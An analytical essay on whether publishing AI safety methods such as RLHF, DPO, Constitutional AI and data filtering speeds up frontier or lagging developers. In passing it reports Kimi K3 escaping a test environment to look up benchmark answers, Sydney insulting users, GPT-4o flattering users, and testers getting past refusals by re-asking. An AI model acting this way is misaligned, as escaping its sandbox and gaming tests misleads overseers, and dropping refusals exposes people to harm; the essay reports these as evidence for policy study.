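RLHF would have sped up the frontier only a little if a simpler method could have done the same job, even if nobody else was about to use RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training on good conversations. He attributed its success to the chat format, easy access and the public's failure to notice how much models had improved since GPT-3. He also thought OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, was only modestly different from its text-davinci-002, which had supervised training on answers that people rated highly.

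In the InstructGPT experiments, which offer a more direct comparison, contractors preferred the largest RLHF model to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. That is a clear preference, but the supervised model was already much better than plain GPT-3. The percentage also measures how often people preferred the RLHF answer, not how much better it was or how much more a customer would pay for it.

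Patel asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's fine-tuning tools. Schulman thought that a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough. He said that with several rounds, in which people edited the model's own answers, "you could have gotten pretty close", though this would have been non-trivial. So a company without RLHF could probably have made something like ChatGPT with more work. Nobody has tested this, but Schulman knew better than either Christiano or Habryka how ChatGPT was made.

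News coverage at the time favoured Habryka's side. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* compared ChatGPT with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta withdrew after complaints that it made up historical events. Both used the same basic technology, and the article attributed the difference between them to human feedback. But much of the help it describes came from workers who wrote tailored examples, which are used for supervised training. The comparison therefore shows that human guidance mattered, but not that reinforcement learning did.

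Habryka found what looked like better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, began to argue with users and insult them. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed in a comment under *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* that Sydney was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly trained on sample conversations, without RLHF. Branwen later added that this had been confirmed. Habryka took Sydney as a test of the next best method after RLHF, and concluded that this method produced an economically unviable product.

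Sydney is a messy test, however. One reply noted that it repeated itself far more than other models trained without RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Sydney also searched the web, so users could plant pages for it to read. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, blamed some of its arguments with users on a fault that made it confuse who had said what in long conversations. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and by March Parakhin was describing versions with RLHF. Microsoft kept the chatbot running, so "unviable" was too strong, but it did turn to RLHF within weeks, much as Habryka had predicted.

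DeepMind had already made a cleaner comparison when it developed Sparrow, because it built every version on the same underlying model. Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats, and asked people to trick the chatbot into breaking a particular one. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. It resisted such attacks much better than the simpler versions, and people also preferred its answers to those of a version with supervised training alone. Christiano's claim that supervised training works nearly as well therefore seems more plausible for ordinary questions than for hostile users, and a large company releasing a chatbot to the public has to worry about both.

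### Days, weeks or months

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

Habryka thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable. He argued that many other events, such as the release of GPT-3 or Google's decision not to scale up its models earlier, could be said to have changed AI investment in a similar way, and that effects of this size would add up to far more than the total.

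Habryka defended the figure by estimating total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which another participant thought was much too high. He guessed that investment could vary by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be between 8% and 20% of that. Christiano then offered a correction that supported Habryka's figure. When many independent events push investment up or down, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred events worth $10 billion each would account for all of the variation, because $100 \times 10^2 = 100^2$, so a $10 billion effect from one very successful product is not absurd.

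After seeing how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He guessed that this would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated one to four weeks for the ChatGPT release as a whole. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI and worried about the race between companies.

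These are informal guesses, and neither man claimed they were more than that. They are about the effect of releasing a product, which matters more here than the gap between them. Estimating the effect of publishing RLHF requires two adjustments. The first is to count only the part of ChatGPT's effect that was due to RLHF, which is at least four to eight weeks on Habryka's figures and much less on Christiano's. The second is to subtract whatever would have happened if OpenAI had used RLHF without publishing it. OpenAI developed the method in-house, so it could have released ChatGPT without writing a paper.

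Publishing the papers could speed up only the other companies, and Google and Meta apparently made little use of them until ChatGPT showed that chatbots could be popular. Guest and colleagues cite a report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's release and focused much more on AI products. The product seems to have alarmed Alphabet, rather than the method, since the method had been public for five years. The history of RLHF is therefore good evidence that developing a useful safety method can speed up the frontier, but much weaker evidence that publishing one does.

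### If it was inevitable, was it worth doing?

One reader argued to Christiano that if other people would have built RLHF anyway, the safety researchers who worked on it achieved nothing, and if nobody else would have, they sped up AI, which the reader counted as harm.

If a method is in strong commercial demand, a frontier company will soon find it for itself, so a paper brings the method forward by only a few months. That limits both the acceleration and the safety benefit at that company. Anyone who defends publication by saying that the frontier would have had the method anyway can't also claim a large safety benefit there.

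Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. Most work in science and engineering has its effect by making something happen sooner. If inevitable work had no effect, he pointed out, scaling up language models would also be harmless, because somebody would have done it eventually. And if RLHF did speed up AI, one still has to weigh that harm against the benefits. He had wanted RLHF early because more ambitious safety proposals, such as debate, also involve training a model on expensive human judgements, and researchers could not properly test those proposals until the basic method worked.

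This is a good reply when researchers can use the extra time, but Christiano conceded that the critics' best argument was that researchers often couldn't. Most of the follow-up work to RLHF did not succeed until models were larger than GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers therefore couldn't take the next step during part of the time they had gained by starting early.

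He also thought that much of the acceleration would cancel out. If nobody makes models easy to use, people underestimate them, and investment rises faster once people find out what the models can do. On this view, holding back RLHF would have delayed progress at first and sped it up later. Another reader answered that the delay would be worthwhile if society used it to decide not to rush. That is true, but a single researcher who withholds a method can't make society use the delay that way.

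For many product fixes, publication probably has little effect on safety or speed at the frontier. If every frontier company would fix a fault within a few months anyway, and no later safety work depends on the fix, then publication would mostly affect developers who would have waited longer, for better or worse. This is consistent with the claim that publication mainly helps lagging developers.

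### When the frontier still gains

Frontier companies gain most when none of them has the method yet. Suppose three of them would each take a year to find it, a nonprofit publishes it today, and adopting it takes two months. Each company then has the method ten months early. If each month of early access adds a tenth of a month of progress, the frontier moves forward by one month. These numbers are invented, but the real acceleration likewise depends on how long the companies would have taken to find the method themselves and how much it speeds up their progress.

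Guest and colleagues give an example of an unexpected gain of this kind. Poli and colleagues designed a way for models to handle longer texts, which they wrote "would not have been possible" without inspiration from mechanistic interpretability. Guest and colleagues add that such gains are probably small compared with total progress, since so many people are already trying to build more capable systems. That is reassuring about a typical safety paper, but less so about a method that solves a problem on which all the frontier companies are stuck.

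Publication can also speed up the frontier when one company has the method and an equally advanced rival doesn't. If the rival was ahead in other ways, adopting the method may make its next model the most capable in existence. Otherwise publication doesn't directly raise the highest capability, although closer competition may push the first company to move faster.

Guest and colleagues also describe a financial effect. A more useful model brings in more revenue, which its developer can spend on training the next one. A more useful model can also help with AI research. When a method spreads from one frontier company to another, though, some of the rival's new revenue may come from the first company's customers, so the two companies' combined revenue may rise by less than the rival's.

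### Freeing company staff for other work

A published method can also speed up a company that could easily have invented it. If a nonprofit solves a problem that the company's researchers were about to work on, those researchers can work on something else. Economists call this crowding out, because publicly funded work replaces private work.

The effect on safety depends on what the researchers do next. A company with a separate safety team might move them to work on catastrophic risks that no customer pays to prevent, which could do more good than the published method itself. Researchers on a product team will more likely go on to make the next model more capable. Guest and colleagues point out that the two kinds of work often need the same skills and computing power, so moving between them is fairly easy.

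Crowding out happens only if the company hasn't already done the work. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, outside researchers have to guess what companies are doing internally, so they may spend a year on a problem that a company solved long ago. In that case, publishing their solution frees nobody at that company for other work, and the outsiders could have spent the year on a neglected problem.

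In the forum debates over RLHF, one participant suggested leaving it to capability researchers, who needed it for their products anyway, so that safety researchers could work on the problems it doesn't solve. Another wanted to keep private any research on making RLHF more efficient, but was happy to see research on safety methods that build on it. Someone questioned that distinction in reply. More efficient RLHF would let developers use a few careful experts instead of many hurried workers, which is good for safety. Some of the methods that build on RLHF, such as training a model against deliberate attacks, might be what a company needs before it will risk releasing a product. It can be hard to tell in advance which research a company would otherwise have paid for.

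### What frontier companies take from outside researchers

The recent public evidence is mostly about testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that since GPT-4 the company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models before release, with outside teams using their own methods. A company can learn from such tests what to fix but not how to fix it, so they are less likely than a new training method to speed up its work.

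Companies also help outside researchers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic runs a fellowship, provides many mentors for the research programme MATS and gives safety researchers free use of its models, typically worth $1,000. In 2024 it also offered to pay outside groups to develop new evaluations. The institute found no such mentoring or funding at DeepSeek. A company whose staff mentor a project will usually know the results before they are published, so publication does little or nothing to speed it up. A lagging developer without such contacts has to wait for the paper.

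None of this shows how often frontier companies adopt training methods from outsiders' papers. Anthropic staff co-wrote papers on the two closest cases, inoculation prompting and the open version of character training. Both fit the view that frontier companies learn little from publication, but two cases is a very small sample, and companies have no particular reason to announce which ideas they took from others. If companies named the source of each safety method in their risk reports, outsiders could begin to count how many came from published work.

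## Have lagging developers used published safety methods?

Many developers of open-weight models release a technical report with the weights that names the methods they used. These reports show that lagging developers have adopted published methods for shaping a model's behaviour, sometimes within months of publication. They mostly wanted to make their models more useful, though, and the method they adopted most widely came from academics who hadn't presented it as safety work. There is much less evidence that lagging developers have adopted methods that outsiders did publish as safety work.

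### How Direct Preference Optimization works

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is awkward because the developer has to run several models at once, and the model in training has to keep writing new answers for the reward model to score. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method is usually called DPO.

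RLHF aims for answers with a high reward, but it also penalises the model for drifting too far from a frozen copy of itself, the reference model. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those it learned from. For any reward $r$, a known formula gives the model that strikes the best balance:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

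Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula for the best model starts with the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. The term $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. Calculating it would mean adding up a term for every possible answer to the prompt, which takes far too much computation, so the formula is hard to use directly.

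Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

RLHF assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $Z$ term, and subtracting one from the other removes it. What remains is a set of probabilities that the developer can calculate directly. The developer can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model to minimise

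$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $s(y) = \beta \log\bigl(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$ is what remains of the reward for answer $y$, $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a probability. Take $\beta = 1$. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference model, so the predicted chance that the person prefers $y_w$ is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the predicted chance rises to 80%. Each update pushes hardest on the pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could ruin the model.

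A developer that uses DPO collects pairs of answers with the better one marked, computes how likely each answer is under the model and under the frozen copy, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. The model doesn't have to generate any text during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the same practical advantages of much simpler implementation and more stable training.

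The Stanford team tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4, used as the judge, rated the DPO model's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO 58% of the time. For dialogue, the team trained on 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had made public. An RLHF model they downloaded for comparison did no better than the base model it was built from, so they compared DPO with picking the best of 128 answers, which takes much more computing, and found DPO about as good. The tests show that a small team could get good results without specialist staff, but not that DPO matched the RLHF that OpenAI or Anthropic ran in 2023 with such staff and their own data.

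Rafailov and colleagues mentioned safety among the reasons for controlling what a model does, but they presented DPO as a simpler and less computationally demanding way to train on preferences. They concluded that it "meaningfully reduces the barrier to training more language models from human preferences". DPO is a safety method only in the sense that RLHF is one, since it does the same job more simply. Frontier companies already used RLHF in their products, so they could train models on human preferences even if they didn't have DPO.

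### From Stanford to Llama 3

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, used DPO for its Zephyr model in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper came out. The team started with a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral and trained it on conversations that ChatGPT had written. It then took a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored several models' answers to each prompt. The team paired the best answer with a worse one and ran DPO on the pairs, so the process needed no human raters.

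Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks a model's answers out of ten. Meta's Llama 2 chat model scored 6.86, although it had ten times as many parameters and Meta had trained it with RLHF. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because the two models also had different base models and training data. Hugging Face wanted a more helpful model and stated that the work did not consider whether the model produced harmful outputs or gave illegal advice.

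Mistral followed in December 2023, making the chat version of its Mixtral model with supervised training and then DPO. It reported a score of 8.30 on MT-Bench, the best of any open-weight model at the time. It gave no score for a version without DPO, so outsiders can't tell how much the method contributed.

Meta's July 2024 account of Llama 3 explains more fully why a developer would switch to DPO. Meta already had a working form of RLHF from Llama 2. It tried reinforcement learning again for Llama 3, but found that DPO needed less computing power on large models and gave better results, especially at following instructions. Meta still used a reward model to choose the best of several answers for supervised training. It also added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer, and Maiya and colleagues later borrowed that term for their open version of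 character training.

Llama 3 is also the case in which Meta used DPO for safety as well as usefulness. Meta included both hostile prompts and harmless prompts that look suspicious in the preference data, so that the model would learn when to refuse. Meta was not far behind the frontier by then. It described its largest Llama 3 model as comparable to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier.

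Alibaba used DPO for its Qwen2 models, which it described in the same month as Llama 3. DeepSeek used DPO for its first general chat models but had gone back to reinforcement learning by May 2024, when it released DeepSeek-V2. DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model try new answers and learn which ones work. That difference matters more for training a model to solve problems than for training it to be pleasant. A developer may therefore get a method early but benefit from it only until it has the resources to use a better one.

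DPO fits the claim about lagging developers fairly well. It gave teams with little reinforcement learning experience a usable substitute for RLHF, while companies that had already paid for RLHF had less to gain. But OpenAI, a frontier developer, also began offering DPO in December 2024 to customers who wanted to fine-tune its models. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI also used DPO to train those models.

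### Constitutional AI at DeepSeek

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI for safety and published it in December 2022, and a lagging developer later said it had used the method. The case is a useful comparison, but it can't show what happens when a nonprofit publishes a method that frontier companies keep private, because a frontier company published this one.

DeepSeek reported using what it called the constitutional AI approach to train DeepSeek-V3, two years after Anthropic's paper. It used the approach for open-ended requests, such as a request for an essay, where it could not check answers automatically as it could for mathematics and code. The model itself judged candidate answers several times, and its votes served as the feedback for training. DeepSeek could add written principles to steer the votes. It credited the approach with a marked improvement on subjective evaluations, but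 gave no separate figure for its effect.

Anthropic wanted to make a model harmless without thousands of hours of human labelling, while DeepSeek seems to have mainly wanted a cheap way to judge responses. DeepSeek published no constitution with the report, so outsiders can't tell how many of its principles, if any, were about safety. Constitutional AI works with whatever principles the developer writes. Maiya and colleagues note that it can shape a model's behaviour with a principle as general as "do what's best for humanity", but a developer could also write one about clear prose.

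Two years is much longer than the five months DPO took to reach Zephyr. One likely reason is that Constitutional AI needs a model good enough to judge its own answers, and a lagging developer has to wait until it has one. DPO needs only pairs of answers, from any source. A looser version of Anthropic's idea spread much sooner. Ten months after Anthropic's paper, Hugging Face was already using a frontier company's model as a judge. It trained Zephyr using scores from GPT-4, which had written instructions to rate answers for qualities such as honesty and truthfulness.

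### Open character training

The open recipe for character training comes closest to the situation in the claim, because a team mostly from outside the frontier companies published in full what those companies had kept partly private. Part of the recipe uses DPO to train the model to prefer a stronger model's in-character answers to its own ordinary ones.

The stronger model was GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The team also used Meta's Llama 3.3, another open-weight model, to help write the prompts. They trained only small sets of added parameters, which costs much less than changing the whole model. The process didn't require access to a frontier company's models, so a lagging developer could run it without anyone's permission.

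The results suggest that the recipe's last stage, in which the model describes its own character, is worth including. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model then answered the prompt "Tell me more". A model that has learned its character only shallowly tends to return to the original model's style. Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the intended character. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for two of the three models and 0.86 for Qwen. Without the self-description stage, the scores were between 0.66 and 0.84.

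A developer selling a product would want to examine the side effects. General ability mostly held up, but when the team trained Qwen to have a character devoted to human flourishing, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%, even though that character is supposed to tell people hard truths. The same training raised Qwen's score on a test of common-sense language understanding by almost 11 points. Gemma showed no such drop in truthfulness and Llama's score fell by about three points, so the effect may depend on the model. The same method can also produce a character that deliberately gives harmful advice, and the team restricted access to the riskier models.

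This evidence shows that a lagging developer could use the published version, but not that any has. The experiments used small models, and outside researchers' success with Qwen doesn't show that Alibaba adopted the method. One co-author, Nathan Lambert, worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that trains its own open models, so the method could easily have reached at least one developer's training process. Until a developer reports using it, the case is evidence that lagging developers can use such methods, but not that they want to.

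### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Unlike the other methods, training-data filtering is meant to make a model worse at something. The developer removes material on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. This appeals especially to people who work on open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch off separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, but can't easily add the missing knowledge.

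O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea on biology that could help somebody make a weapon. The team came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Its filter works in three steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on risky biology and makes a list of telltale terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. About 92% of documents don't contain enough of them to raise suspicion, and they stay in the training data without further review.
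3. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, reads the remainder and removes those that it judges dangerous.

The filtering took a day and a half on 80 specialised chips and used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training the model. The team filtered most of the training data more cautiously, skipping the classifier and removing everything that the word search had flagged, about 8% of documents. It then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

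Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and didn't make them worse at anything else the team measured. Further training on harmful material usually undid earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. None of the defences the team tried could withstand an attack that combined further training with looked-up information. The team released its code, data and a collection of models, so any developer could copy the filter.

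Frontier companies already had the general idea of filtering. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call it an intuitive measure and note that developers have commonly blocked websites full of adult or toxic content. They also cite a test on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models in which one form of filtering was ineffective. To explain the mixed results, they tentatively suggest that filtering works when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but does less to change simple tendencies, such as toxicity, or to remove a narrow topic. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

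### Did Moonshot copy it?

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar to limit its model's hacking ability. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to. The company traced this to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between the main training and post-training, and in the tasks for reinforcement learning. It removed the material from both before releasing the weights, and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

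Moonshot then measured the effect of the filtering by comparing the released model with an unfiltered version. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%.

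The filter reduced the new model's hacking skills, but only slightly. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the same tasks. The new model gained about 48 points over K3 with the filter and would have gained about 57 without it, so removing the data reduced the improvement by roughly a sixth. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a competing open-weight model, scored 85.7%, so people who want a capable hacking model without restrictions could download that one instead.

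Moonshot's approach broadly resembles *Deep Ignorance*, but the evidence doesn't show that it came from there. Maier, who gives the fullest account of the decision, attributes it to Moonshot's own discovery about its training data and mentions no outside research. A difference between the two methods may also explain the modest result. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before any training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security. If Moonshot had been following the published method closely, it would have started earlier, although that would have meant retraining an enormous model from scratch.

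The idea of removing hacking material from training data to make a model worse at hacking is also simple enough that a company could easily have thought of it alone. *Deep Ignorance* added a filter that takes little compute and evidence that the effect survives tampering, but there is no sign that Moonshot used either. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore shows that a lagging developer will sometimes adopt a safety method that makes its model less capable, but it isn't a confirmed case of a published method spreading.

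Moonshot had reasons to do this that had little to do with making a better product. The company said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and pointed out that its model was still behind closed ones that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot was also under scrutiny. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had examined its previous model, K3, for the British and American governments. In August, K3 had escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the release. A developer in that position might adopt a safety method in order to be allowed to publish its weights, so even a method that removes capability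 can have some commercial value.

### The timeline

The table counts calendar months from the publication of each method to the adopter's model or report.

| Method | What frontier companies already had | Adopter | Months | Reported result | Adopter's apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (May 2023) | RLHF | Zephyr (October 2023) | 5 | 7.34 on MT-Bench, against 6.86 for a much larger model | Usefulness |
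| DPO | RLHF | Mixtral (December 2023) | 7 | 8.30 on MT-Bench | Usefulness |
| DPO | RLHF | Llama 3 (July 2024) | 14 | Less computing power and better instruction-following than reinforcement learning | Both |
| Constitutional AI (December 2022) | Anthropic invented it | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 24 | Better open-ended answers, with no separate figure | Usefulness |
| Open character training (November 2025) | Private versions | None established | n/a | n/a | n/a |
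| *Deep Ignorance* filter (August 2025) | Filtering of various kinds | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026), with no known link to the paper | 14 | Hacking score of 81%, against 90.5% without filtering | Safety, and perhaps permission to release |

These intervals are upper limits on adoption time, because a developer may start using a method months before it releases a model. They also include both the time before the developer took an interest in the method and the time it needed to make the method work. Llama 3 came out nine months after Zephyr, but Meta may not have needed nine more months to understand DPO. Meta already had RLHF and was training much larger models, so it had less reason to hurry.

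### Why published methods suit open-weight developers

Academics and nonprofits can seldom experiment on the training of a closed frontier model, so they work with models they can download. Rafailov and colleagues used EleutherAI's open models GPT-J and Pythia. Maiya and colleagues used Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and the early experiments on inoculation prompting also used Qwen. A paper that reports results on Qwen shows Alibaba's staff what the method does to their own model, and the code usually runs on it without changes. A frontier company with a different model design and private software has to adapt the method first, then test whether it still works.

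Lagging developers can also help safety research. Casper and colleagues point out that when DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier. A lagging developer that releases its weights gets free outside help in finding and fixing the model's faults, whether or not the researchers want to support the company.

Outside researchers also work on some problems that mainly affect open-weight developers. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor its use, block dangerous requests, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after an update made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3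 million times a month. Safeguards for open weights have to be part of the model and survive attempts to remove them. Thousands of modified open-weight models with their safeguards disabled are already in circulation. A method that resists this kind of tampering is very useful to a developer that releases weights and wants them to stay safe, but less useful to one that never releases them.

However, lagging developers with large models can't assume that published methods will work for them. The experiments with DPO, character training and data filtering all used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, roughly 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. DPO also worked on large models, as Llama 3 showed, but Meta had to adjust it. For filtering, Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, would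 need much more thorough filters. A developer may not find out that a filter didn't work until the end of a long, expensive training run. Academic results are therefore most useful to lagging developers with small models, or to those that can pay for the larger tests that the academics couldn't afford.

### What the adopted methods have in common, and what is missing

The two methods with documented adopters, DPO and Constitutional AI, both made training less expensive. DPO replaced a difficult kind of training, and Constitutional AI replaced much of the human labelling. Adopters didn't have to care about safety to use either method, and they could choose what to train for, whether refusals, as Meta did with DPO, or helpfulness alone, as Hugging Face did. This supports the idea that commercial value drives adoption. It also means that developers may adopt a safety method without using it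 for safety.

Two methods are a small sample, and a biased one, because they are well known for having been widely adopted. Most published safety methods may have had no effect on any commercial model, but developers don't write reports about ignoring a paper or about trying a method and giving up. O'Brien and colleagues are an exception. They tried training a model on artificial documents, a technique from Anthropic's alignment team, and had trouble making it work at scale. They also decided against testing a published method for making models resistant to tampering, because earlier work had found it costly, delicate and not very resistant. If they had been a company, there would probably be no public record of either decision, and a count of adoptions would have missed both methods.

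Even successful adoption often goes unrecorded. A technical report is likely to mention DPO, which has a name and a paper to cite, but a developer that picks up a trick from the appendix of a safety paper may not remember where it came from. Casper and colleagues complain that the documents developers publish with their models often leave out basic facts about data filtering, such as how much material they removed. Without those facts, it's hard to tell whose method a developer used, or whether it used one at all.

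The most serious bias in this evidence is that Hugging Face, Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek all described their training publicly, while the companies with the strongest closed models disclose much less about theirs. A frontier company could have used DPO in every model since 2023 without any outsider knowing. The technical reports are therefore good evidence that lagging developers use published methods, but not that they use them more than frontier companies do.

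## How much does publication add to the other ways lagging developers catch up?

A lagging developer that uses a published method might have managed without the publication. If the DPO paper had never appeared, Hugging Face might have found another shortcut for training Zephyr, hired someone who knew one, or relied more heavily on GPT-4's answers. The publication's contribution is the time it saves over the quickest of these alternatives. Nobody seems to have measured that time for a safety method, so the best available evidence is about how lagging developers catch up in general.

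### How many months behind?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

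A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate made on a release day will look better for open-weight developers than one made a month later. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if chance could plausibly explain the closed model's higher score. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the gap in the same data was six months.

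The choice of tests can matter even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the same model looked about two months behind. CAISI treated the models as students and the test problems as exam questions. It assumed that a model with ability $\theta$ solves a problem of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

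$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

and looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The method gives each model one overall score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The individual results show where the two estimates differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% on a 2024 mathematics competition, the same as OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers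 do this more aggressively.

Estimates also differ by subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open-weight model six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

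So the gap is between three and ten months for models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap between developers may be wider.

These figures show roughly how far behind lagging developers are, but not how much publication helps them catch up, because the figures already include its effect. Without published research, the gap might be a year. The figures also measure general ability, and a developer can be four months behind at coding but much further behind at making a model refuse dangerous requests. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to break into systems. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this just by asking again.

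### Distillation copies behaviour without the recipe

A lagging developer can learn a lot from a frontier model without knowing how it was trained. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

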